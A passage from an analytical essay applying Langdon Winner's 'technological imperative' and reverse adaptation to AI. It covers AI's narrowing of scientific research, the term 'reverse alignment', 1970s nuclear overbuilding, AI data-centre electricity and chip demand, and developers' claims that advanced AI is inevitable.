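Science is a good place to look for changed goals because scientists have some freedom to choose their questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent.

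Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of the research with software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space. They drew batches of papers and calculated how far each batch spread. The batches of AI papers spread 4.63 percent less than the batches of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that fewer of them were building on each other's work.

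The likely reason is that AI needs data. Hao and colleagues found that how much AI researchers used was almost unrelated to their topic's popularity or funding, but depended a good deal on how much data was available. They compare this to searching under a lamppost because the light is better there. If scientists choose questions because AI can answer them, they are adjusting their goals to suit the tool.

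However, the 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much, and AI papers are so small a share of the total that they could hardly have had such an effect. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Scientists who already preferred data-rich topics may have been quicker to take up AI. Most of the evidence concerns older techniques, and the results for generative AI are preliminary, though they point the same way.

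A different kind of AI tool had nearly the opposite effect. AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which otherwise require slow and costly experiments to determine. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein 2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Early drug development has not yet shown a similar increase, and biologists still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

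The two findings are compatible. A tool that needs data draws researchers toward subjects that already have plenty, while AlphaFold2 supplied data on proteins that had none. The way AlphaFold2 changed scientists' choices still illustrates Dewey's point that new means suggest new ends, but in this case the range of questions widened.

### Two meanings of "reverse alignment"

AI researchers use "alignment" for the task of making AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values. Two works published in 2026 used "reverse alignment", one for a remedy and the other for a harm.

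Weyl, Evans and White (2026) propose "reverse alignment" as the remedy in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay in the magazine Noema that a coalition of 23 people supported. Weyl and White work at Microsoft, and Evans worked on the study of narrowing in science. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could do serious harm in a society whose institutions were not ready for it. Reverse alignment means redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that people can use AI safely and share the benefits. They point out that factories gained most from electric motors when owners rearranged the work around them instead of just replacing the steam engine.

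Much of this program leaves organizations' goals unchanged. In their plan for health care, AI would handle paperwork and supply chains while doctors and nurses gave patients more attention. In government, permanent records of AI-assisted decisions would help legislatures check the executive. One of the dangers they list, "execution without verification", fits the overloaded reviewers at He and colleagues' software company fairly well. *Reverse alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the argument plausible but warned that such deep reform would be hard to get right.

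Some of the coalition's supporters go further. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, an account of a meeting in August 2026, reports a claim by Galen Hines-Pierce, one of the contributors, that institutions take the shape of the leading information technology of their time. The account concludes that today's AI already shows "the shape to build toward", which comes close to recommending reverse adaptation. The historical claim is also doubtful. Hines-Pierce pairs the international financial institutions founded at Bretton Woods in 1944 with assembly lines and standardized accounting, but the Noema essay traces those institutions to the Depression and two world wars. Even if institutions had always resembled their tools, that would not show that they should. A minority at the meeting wanted political organizing that did not depend on advanced computing.

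Weyl and colleagues themselves give a good example of the danger. India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, covers more than 1.3 billion people and helped bring banking to hundreds of millions. But when the system failed to recognize people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions. In those cases, the goal of feeding hungry people gave way to the system's requirements.

*The message hidden within the pattern* (2026), a philosophical paper in the journal AI and Society, argues that there are two ways to bring machines and human values into line. Engineers can try to make machines respect complex human values, which is notoriously difficult, or people can simplify their values until machines can satisfy them. The paper calls the second the "reverse alignment problem" and says it has already begun. It draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which people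 reduce a rich value to a simple measure and then adopt the measure as their own. For example, software that claims to read emotions has to turn messy feelings into something it can detect and count.

Value capture is very close to what Winner feared from the college entrance test, and it is just as hard to demonstrate. The token rankings are poor evidence for it, because many employees tried to raise their rankings while openly despising the measure, and their employers dropped it when the bills arrived. Stronger evidence would come from people who had forgotten, or had never known, what the measure was meant to represent.

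Education may provide examples of organizations changing their goals to suit generative AI, because each new class of students has no memory of the old arrangement. Weyl and colleagues observe that colleges have always taught close reading and structured argument as by-products of teaching a subject. Because students can now hand in polished work without understanding it, Weyl and colleagues want teachers to state which abilities matter. They also propose two kinds of examination. One would forbid electronic help, which would protect an existing aim and change only how teachers test it. The other would test what students can do with AI that was impossible before, which would add a new aim.

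A college that kept only the AI-assisted examination might well find after some years that neither its students nor its younger teachers missed the ability to argue unaided. Keeping an unaided examination as well would let people compare students' work with and without AI, and so judge whether they really endorsed the new aim.

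## The technological imperative: what a technology requires once chosen

Unlike reverse adaptation, the technological imperative need not change what people want. It can still commit them to a great deal of work and expense, because a technology cannot run until people provide what it needs. Winner described technologies as structures whose conditions of operation demand "the restructuring of their environments". He added that there is nothing occult about this. Anyone can list what has to happen before a given machine will work.

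Winner distinguished instrumental requirements from economic ones. Instrumental requirements are the parts, skills and organization that keep a device in working order. A power station, for example, needs turbines, maintenance routines and a grid to carry its output. Economic requirements are resources such as fuel, labor, materials and information. A new technique can create a shortage of something nobody had thought of as a resource. Winner remarked that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them. He admitted that the distinction is sometimes hard to draw. A power station's operators are labor, which is an economic requirement, but their skills are also an instrumental requirement because the station can't work without them.

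Sometimes people meet a technology's requirements before it arrives. Governments that wanted to industrialize studied countries that had already done so and tried to create the same conditions at home. The economist W. W. Rostow thought these preparations had to change people's lives deeply, with impersonal judgments of job performance partly replacing warm family ties. Claims about what a technology requires need checking one at a time. A steam engine won't run without fuel, but families owned and managed many early factories.

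Winner's main illustration comes from the historian David Landes. Textile machines created a demand for power, and so for coal and steam engines. Building the engines and machines took iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam also made factory cities possible, and these cities used iron in their mills and in their water and sewage systems. The need to transport all these goods helped bring about railroads and steamships, which used still more iron and coal.

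Only some of these links are requirements. An iron engine requires iron. But Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, begun in 1771, ran on water power, and canals carried coal and cotton before railroads did. Mill owners needed power and transport, and steam eventually supplied both more conveniently. Landes himself wrote that the opportunity and the new technology "combined" to produce the railroad. Much of his chain shows how one technology can make another worth having without requiring it.

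### Ways out of the argument

Winner called the logic of the imperative "the pragmatic rationale of necessary action". Applied to a family's heating, it goes like this:

1. We want X, a warm house.
2. We have chosen M, electric heaters, as the means.
3. M will not work without N, a supply of electricity.
4. So we must supply N.

Someone who ignores this argument will end up with a cold heater. But the first three lines show only that the family must supply N or do without M, and people who treat the choice of heaters as final forget that doing without M is an option.

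The family could give up part of X by heating only the rooms it uses. It could replace M with a gas furnace. Or it could insulate the roof and get the same warmth from less electricity. This last option is easy to miss because it is consistent with every premise. The heaters do need electricity, but the amount isn't part of the argument.

Each way out takes money or effort, and usually more of it as time passes. A builder who installs electric heaters saves the price of a gas pipe and a flue, and a later owner who wants gas has to pay for both. Winner's argument is more convincing about this later stage, when earlier decisions have created a real, though conditional, constraint. He thought that even people who choose carefully may not see what they are committing to, because they discover the technology's full requirements only afterward. He granted that any serious commitment works like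 this, and compared having a technology to having a child.

The word "we" also groups together people who may never have met, such as the family that wants to be warm, the builder who chose the heaters and the people who live beside a new power station. The station's neighbors didn't choose M, so the argument gives them no reason to accept N, though they may have other reasons.

### From requirement to duty

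Winner wrote that the imperative also becomes a moral standard when a technology supplies things that people regard as necessities. Once water pumps, hospitals and refrigerators run on electricity, a person who opposes a new power station seems to oppose all of these, and others attribute the opposition to "malice, stupidity, or madness". When Winner wrote that we must build as many power plants as the need requires, he was giving the reasoning of people who have accepted the imperative, not his own.

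The writer Doug Hill similarly argued in a 2012 essay on the sociology site The Society Pages that people could in theory detach themselves from the systems they rely on, but that the disruption would make this impossible in practice. One of his examples was Japan, where the economics minister called abandoning nuclear power "idealistic but very unrealistic" after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011.

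Japan soon tested this when it ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015, although they had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the accident. Utilities burned more imported gas, coal and oil, and households and firms used less power. This was expensive and increased emissions, and Japan has since restarted some of its reactors. The minister may therefore have been right that giving up nuclear power permanently was a bad choice. But the country kept functioning without it for almost two years, so its people could weigh the drawbacks of doing without reactors as they would those of any other policy.

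### Other meanings of the phrase

Many writers use "technological imperative" for the belief that people ought to do whatever they have become able to do. The planner Hasan Ozbekhan gave this belief a slogan in the subtitle of *The Triumph of Technology* (1967), "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", which reverses the old principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He wanted planners to set norms first and then assess what was feasible in light of them. *The Language of Nature and Artificial Intelligence in Patient Care* (2023) describes the same belief as the rule that "everything that can be done should be done".

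Oppenheimer's remark that the hydrogen bomb program was too "technically sweet" to argue about is an example of the belief that "can implies ought", which is a reason for choosing a technology. Winner's imperative applies once people have chosen one, and the remark isn't an example of it because nobody needed the bomb to make an earlier device work.

In medicine, the "technological imperative" means the tendency to use any treatment that might help, whatever it costs. Mechanic (1977), in *The Growth of Medical Technology and Bureaucracy*, credits this sense to the economist Victor Fuchs. His own explanation gives as much weight to financing as to technology. Insurers and governments had taken over many of the bills without carefully controlling what doctors ordered, and American health spending rose from 4 percent of the gross national product in 1940 to 8.6 percent in 1976. The share rose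 more slowly in England, where the government set budgets in advance. This suggests that spending depends on how a country pays for treatments as well as on which treatments exist.

Shim, Russ and Kaufman (2008), in *Late-Life Cardiac Interventions and the Treatment Imperative*, describe how people experience the tendency. They interviewed American doctors, heart patients aged 72 to 86, and the patients' families. One doctor compared the series of procedures to a "speeding train". Each procedure seemed only slightly more or less risky than the last, so there was never an obvious place to stop. Most of the patients said nobody had offered them the option of no treatment.

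This is closer to Winner's imperative, because one step leads to another. But a stent, the small tube that holds an artery open, doesn't stop working if the patient later refuses a defibrillator. The earlier procedure makes the later one easier to justify but doesn't require it. Shim and colleagues also deny that the momentum is inevitable. They cite evidence that older patients tend to get less aggressive heart treatment than may be medically justified, and they advise doctors to say explicitly that a patient may decline procedures meant only to prolong life.

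People can also use the phrase as an excuse. Hofmann (2002), in *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?*, argues that no imperative frees anyone from responsibility for developing or using a medical technology. He argues that new possibilities increase people's responsibility, especially their duty to assess the technology properly. The same reasoning applies to Winner's version. If people need N only as long as they keep M, then those who could give up M are partly responsible for the decision to supply N.

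Pressure from rivals is also different from the technological imperative. The Skolt herders' snowmobiles needed fuel and spare parts, which is the imperative in Winner's sense, but herders who bought one only to keep up with their neighbors were responding to rivalry. An agreement among all the herders could have eased the pressure to buy, but any snowmobile would still have needed fuel. When AI developers say they must build more capable systems because others will, they are appealing to rivalry.

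### Hughes's reverse salient

The historian Thomas Hughes studied what engineers do when a system lacks something it needs. He called a part that holds back the rest a "reverse salient". TU Delft's *Systems approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides, compares it to a section of a front line that has fallen behind.

Hughes's best-known example is Thomas Edison's electricity network of the 1880s. It supplied direct current at a low voltage, and sending it more than a short distance took too much expensive copper. Edison introduced a three-wire system that needed less copper, but this only eased the problem. Other engineers solved it with alternating current, which transformers could raise to a high voltage for transmission and lower again for the customer. In Winner's terms, Edison's system (M) needed a cheap way to send power over long distances (N), and engineers eventually got N by replacing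 M.

Both Hughes and Winner explain how a gap in a system attracts money and talent. Hughes's account leaves more room for choice because engineers can improve the lagging part or redesign the system around it. It also shows that the gap depends on a goal. Edison's network could serve customers near the generator well, and its short range became a serious defect only because companies wanted to reach people farther away. A claim that a system has a bottleneck therefore raises the questions of what the person making it wants the system to achieve and who chose that goal.

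### How many power plants?

Winner used electricity as an example, and American utilities were testing it on a large scale as he wrote. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, fast enough to double in a decade, and the utilities expected this to continue. In 1974 their reliability council forecast that peak demand would rise by more than 7 percent a year over the next ten years. But electricity sales grew by only about a quarter between 1973 and 1983, or 2.3 percent a year, and the council repeatedly lowered its forecasts.

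The difference between these rates is larger than it looks. Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatts at its peak and meets all new demand with nuclear plants of 1,200 megawatts each.

| Growth per year | Peak demand after ten years | New plants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 19,700 megawatts | about 8 |
| 2.3% | 12,600 megawatts | about 2 |

A nuclear plant could take ten years to plan and build, so utilities had to order reactors long before they knew which rate was right. They eventually canceled about a hundred, including every one they ordered from 1974 to 1978.

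The most famous failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency local public utilities in Washington State used to build power plants together. It set out to build three nuclear plants under a 1968 plan and later added two more. In 1976 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold the region's cheap hydroelectric power, warned utilities that from 1983 it might be unable to meet their growing needs. Eighty-eight utilities agreed to pay for the two extra plants whether or not they ever produced power.

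Costs soared, construction fell behind and demand slowed. The Supply System abandoned the two extra plants in 1982. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's utilities had lacked authority to sign the contracts. The agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. It completed only one of its five plants, which began producing electricity in 1984 and is still running.

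The argument for building the nuclear plants was based on a fixed demand for electricity, but demand depended on the price. Rates in the Northwest rose steeply, partly to pay for the plants, and customers responded by using less. Building the plants thus helped reduce the demand that was supposed to justify them.

Seattle's city council had rejected the argument in time, voting in 1976 to stay out of the two extra plants. The city's utility had considered taking a share in them, but *Energy 1990*, a study, predicted slower growth in demand and found that saving electricity would be cheaper than generating more. In 1980 Congress passed a law that required planners in the Northwest to treat conservation as a source of power and to give it priority where it was cost-effective.

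Electrical appliances do need electricity, but planners were wrong to conclude from this that a particular number of power plants was required. They had a good reason to err on the high side, since a shortage can do more damage than a surplus and a new plant can't be built quickly. This justifies some spare capacity, but hardly a promise to pay for plants that might never run. Utilities face the same difficulty today when they forecast how much power AI data centers will use.

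### Technocracy without technocrats

Technocracy usually means rule by technical experts. Ellul thought large systems would become so closely connected that only the state could coordinate them, and that an elite of planners would then hold the real power. Winner noted that researchers who looked for such an elite had found mixed evidence. He also doubted that the last step toward central control would happen, because large organizations pursuing their own ends would probably have the will and the power to resist it.

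Winner therefore redefined technocracy as the influence of the technological imperative and reverse adaptation on public life, when they appear to a whole society "with the force of overwhelming necessity". In public debate, the imperative is presented as a general need, such as more electricity, and reverse adaptation as a particular project, such as the persistent campaign for a new manned bomber. On this view, it matters little who makes the decisions or whether they have any technical training, because senators and voters know enough about jobs and power supplies to reach the expected conclusion themselves. They regard that conclusion as political realism.

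The Supply System partly fits this description. Local utility commissioners made up most of its board, and many of them were farmers or small businessmen rather than nuclear experts. But the public showed less sign of reverse adaptation. Customers still wanted cheap power and were angry when their bills rose. In 1981 Washington's voters passed an initiative that required public approval before agencies could borrow for large new power plants.

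The case also shows that Winner's definition of technocracy is ambiguous. He wrote about how necessities appear to a society, but also about decisions that any intelligent person in power would have to make if given accurate information. Much of the Northwest had technocracy in the first sense in 1976, because officials felt they had no choice. Seattle's vote is a counterexample to the second sense, in which no sensible official could have decided otherwise.

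Officials may also claim necessity when they have other motives. While Winner was writing, Lockheed was revealed to have paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands to secure a market for its airplanes. He remarked that the earlier government debates had given listeners no reason to suspect anything but a freely chosen public purpose. He treated the bribes as a corrupt form of the same technological politics, but asking which officials took them seems more useful in this case.

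## Electricity and chips for AI: a test of the imperative

Nobody disputes that AI models need chips and that chips need electricity. The open question is how much, which American utilities misjudged in the 1970s and which now involves far more money. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that five technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and it expected the figure to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. These companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas.

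Winner's imperative applies to this spending only as far as AI already in use requires it. Much of the money is for models that nobody has trained yet and customers who have not yet appeared.

### From a model to a power plant

According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a model needs roughly 100 trillion calculations to answer a question, and training a leading model takes about a trillion times as many. Only specialized chips can do this at a useful speed, but how many are needed depends on the task. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (4 billion kilowatt-hours) a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume. Generating video or running agents, which carry out long tasks with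 little supervision, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A company that is short of chips can offer a smaller model or charge more for the heaviest uses.

AI chips also need very fast memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, found in its *Data Insights* that supplies of this memory and of chip packaging limited production in 2025. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Some of the same factories make memory for ordinary phones and computers. The market researcher IDC said that AI orders and supply agreements took about half of available memory capacity, and it expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026, Android Authority reported that December. People who never use AI therefore help pay for its memory needs when they buy a phone. Memory makers can build more factories, though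 this takes years, and engineers can design models that need less memory.

The chips then need a building. By 2027 a rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Less than half of the power in an AI data center reaches the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. Companies pack the chips together because this is cheap and efficient, but they could spread the work out. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for training one enormous model across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch expects companies to build bigger single sites first.

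The need for grid connections is especially flexible. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they request, because they keep so much in reserve. At that rate, American data centers would need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030, but 93 gigawatts would be enough for the same computing if they used 80 percent of their connections.

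Data centers could also use less power in the few hours when everyone else wants it most. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent in those hours, the equivalent of shutting down for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky adds that companies would already be doing this if it were easy.

Where grid connections are slow, some developers install their own gas turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days this way. After it installed turbines in Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods. Generating power on site is also difficult. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center's demand, and turbines are scarce. Work had begun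 on only about a fifth of the American projects the IEA tracked by satellite. Data center operators have also signed conditional agreements to buy 45 gigawatts of power from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Finally, governments change rules and spend money to speed up construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to process permits faster for large data centers and the power plants and lines that serve them. The European Union plans "gigafactories", large computing centers for AI. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had described a plan to build seven for about €30 billion. Subsidies are necessary only for getting a certain amount of computing in a certain place by a certain date, not for making the chips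 work, and governments can reconsider the amount, the place and the date.

### How fast demand is growing

A 1-gigawatt site that runs at 80 percent of capacity uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.8), enough for about 660,000 American households at Ostrovsky's average of 29 kilowatt-hours a day. In September 2026 the largest AI site in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was almost this big. Epoch AI estimated that the site's computing equipment alone could draw 946 megawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

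For AI chips as a whole, a simple formula gives the growth in power:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per watt

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that total computing capacity has recently grown by a factor of 2.6 a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. Dividing 2.6 by 1.4 gives 1.86, so the power needed to run all the world's AI chips at full load has been growing by about 86 percent a year. This figure is rough, partly because Epoch measured efficiency and capacity for different kinds of arithmetic.

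Actual electricity use has grown more slowly. The IEA found that AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, which may be before they are installed, and few chips run at full load all year.

Growth of 86 percent a year can't continue for long. Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts. Five more years at the same rate would bring this to more than 600 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 470 that the entire United States now uses on average. Growth has already slowed from its peak. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since.

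The official forecasts are much lower. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 percent a year, and all data centers worldwide to go from 485 terawatt-hours to 950, or about 3 percent of global demand. For the United States alone, Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national consumption. They project 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent, with a range of 521 to 843.

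These forecasts are hard to reconcile. If both central figures were right, the United States would account for two-thirds of the electricity used by the world's data centers. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 projection for the country was only about 430 terawatt-hours, and they attribute the gap to different assumptions about deliveries of servers and chips. Those assumptions change quickly. Recent estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 are as low as half of earlier ones, although the chips are expected to be more powerful and expensive. Meanwhile, the Electric Power Research Institute raised its projections for 2030 by 60 percent in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). Claims that AI "needs" a particular number of power plants therefore depend on uncertain forecasts.

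### The forecast of 1999

People have made alarming forecasts about computers and electricity before. In a 1999 Forbes article, *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used about 8 percent of American electricity and that the digital economy would take half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the article overstated the internet's consumption about eightfold.

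Data centers doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, as Shehabi (2025) recalls in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, and researchers wondered in 2007 whether it would double again by 2011. Instead, growth slowed sharply. Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, found that computing in the world's data centers grew 6.5-fold from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6 percent. Koomey, in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, still warns analysts against a tendency to overestimate the energy that information technology uses.

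The same formula shows what has changed:

| Growth per year | All data centers, 2010–2018 | AI chips, recent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 26% | 160% |
| Compute per unit of power | 25% | 40% |
| Power | under 1% | 86% |

The columns measure computing in different ways, and the second assumes that every chip runs at full load, so only the large differences matter. Efficiency is improving at least as fast as in the 2010s, and perhaps faster, but computing is growing much faster than efficiency.

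Companies also can't repeat some of the earlier savings. In 2007 many data centers used two or three times as much electricity as their computers did, mainly because of cooling. Companies then moved their work to large, well-run cloud centers. Smith and colleagues estimate that AI facilities use only 1.145 times as much electricity as the equipment inside them, so eliminating the overhead entirely would reduce their use by just 13 percent.

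Operators could also save power by leaving servers idle less often. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, servers answering users' requests will do only about 20 percent of the work they could, because companies install enough of them for the busiest hours. Suppose a busy server draws 100 units of power and an idle one draws 20. A server that is busy a fifth of the time averages 36 units. Five of these do the same work as one that is always busy, but draw 180 units instead of 100. Operators could recover some of the difference by giving the idle machines work that can wait until night.

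Growth could also slow for lack of money. According to the IEA, data center investments have become too large for companies to fund alone, so construction will depend on what investors expect AI to earn. The 1999 forecast is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but it doesn't show that today's forecasts are too high. In late 2024, Berkeley Lab forecast that data centers would use between 6.7 and 12 percent of American electricity by 2028. That forecast has held up reasonably well so far, as the latest estimate for 2028 is in the middle of the range.

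### What households pay

PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power. Owners of power plants offer to be available during a future year, and customers pay them for this through their bills. The basic price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024. For the year beginning in June 2027 it was $333.44, the highest that PJM's rules allowed. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the busiest time would pay about $365 a year instead of about $32, if its utility passes on the full price.

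In July 2026, PJM announced that it had secured 138,318 megawatts of capacity for the year beginning in June 2028 (PJM, 2026). The price reached the cap again, and the reserve shortfall grew (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the cost to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over four auctions, data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs.

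Part of this money pays for forecast demand. In 2026, PJM had to estimate how much power data centers would need in 2028, and a higher estimate raises the price for everyone. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame errors in PJM's modeling for $12 billion of unnecessary costs between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing model and has many customers in the AI industry, so it has reasons to blame PJM instead of data centers. But Texas, which has also attracted many data centers, offers some support for their view. It relies less on forecasts to set prices, and Ostrovsky notes that its prices rose much less.

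Data centers do not necessarily raise electricity bills. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for existing lines and power plants. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley Lab study which found that states where demand grew tended to have lower average electricity prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Other customers' bills rise when the spare capacity runs out and they have to share the cost of building more.

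### Refusals and bargains

Many communities have declined to supply what data centers require. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year, and Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large development called Project Blue. In September Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis just before the council was due to vote on it. In October Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

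None of these decisions stopped anyone from using AI. Microsoft looked for another site in the region, and the developers of Project Blue continued outside Tucson's city limits. A refusal therefore has little effect on how much is built overall unless many places do the same. But it shows that a particular town has a choice, and a company that expects refusals has a reason to offer better terms.

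Some of these terms concern when customers use power. In August 2025 Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce some of its AI computing when their grids were under strain. A Texas law passed that year requires large new customers to accept power cuts during emergencies. The IEA recommends giving faster connections to data centers that offer this flexibility. A company can delay a training run for a few hours much more easily than a reply to a customer.

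PJM moved in the same direction in 2026. Its board proposed a plan for curtailing data centers and a special auction to obtain more capacity (Howland, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*, 2026). When PJM sent the auction plan to federal regulators in August, it said that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 and that the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from the costs (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). PJM therefore forecasts a need for more capacity but does not think that households must pay for it.

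### Existing use and expected use

Much of the demand is real. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. The IEA reports that the major providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that demand for agents may soon exceed what the available chips can supply. A software company that has rebuilt its work around AI, like the one He and colleagues studied, would find it costly to stop, so it needs chips and power in Winner's sense.

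But this doesn't determine the amount, because some existing use would disappear if it became expensive. Using AI to climb a leaderboard, as Meta's employees did, doesn't create a need for a power plant. Companies that promote ever heavier uses of AI while warning of a power shortage resemble the electricity companies that advertised luxury appliances during the energy crisis.

Training a new model is a bet, because a model already in service can keep running without a successor, although its owner may need one to keep its customers. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35 percent of the power used by AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20 percent in 2030. Most of the power would then go to serving users, but many of those users exist only in the forecast. American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, only 30 percent of the central estimate for 2030. In the IEA's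 worldwide forecast, consumption in 2025 is about half of the 2030 figure. These shares include computing unrelated to AI, so existing AI use accounts for even less.

Building ahead of demand can still be reasonable, as some spare capacity was in the 1970s. The case for it is strongest for lines and plants that other customers could use if AI companies needed less power than they expected, and weakest for a plant dedicated to one data center, if households would have to pay for the plant when the data center closed or never opened.

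Rules about payment can help separate firm needs from speculative ones. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators decided that new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio would have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they said they needed, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Within a few months, developers' requests to the utility fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13, so more than half of what had looked like a requirement disappeared from its plans once developers had to bear the risk. Some developers may have taken sound projects to other states, and others had probably asked several utilities to supply the same project.

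## Competition and the claim that advanced AI is inevitable

Developers often defend their spending on future models by saying that advanced AI, meaning systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, is coming in any case. This can mean several different things:

- Advanced AI will come whatever anyone does. In 2017 Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, wrote on his blog that "superhuman AI is going to happen", a remark quoted in The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".
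- It will come unless many people act together. In July 2026 employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.
- If we do not build it, someone worse will. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

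The claim that AI will come whatever anyone does is the hardest to defend. AI needs chips, memory, electricity and building permits, and people could refuse to supply them. At most, the claim is a prediction that they won't refuse. In a January essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI almost emerges "spontaneously" from data and computing power, but he also urged democracies to hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and the equipment to make them. That plan makes sense only if people can withhold computing power.

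He also called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he wrote, "We must slow the pace". He had changed his mind about how much people should try to slow AI, but the two essays don't flatly contradict each other. In January he had allowed for "a slight moderation", and in September he still expected progress to seem fast.

The claim that someone worse will otherwise build the technology needs several premises. Other developers must be able to build it about as soon, and they must be likely to handle it worse. The speaker's own work must also slow them down, or at least not speed them up. This last premise is easy to overlook, and it may be false, because a company that releases an impressive model shows its rivals what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more. Every developer can also make the same argument about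 every other. If two companies each think the other would handle the technology worse, at least one is wrong, but both will build it.

### Predictions that help themselves come true

In 1948 Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a belief that is false when people first hold it and becomes true because they act on it. His main example was a run on a bank. Even a sound bank has lent out most of its money, so it can't repay all its depositors at once. If they believe it is failing, they rush to withdraw their savings, and it fails. He also described two nations that expect a war, arm themselves against each other and so help bring it about.

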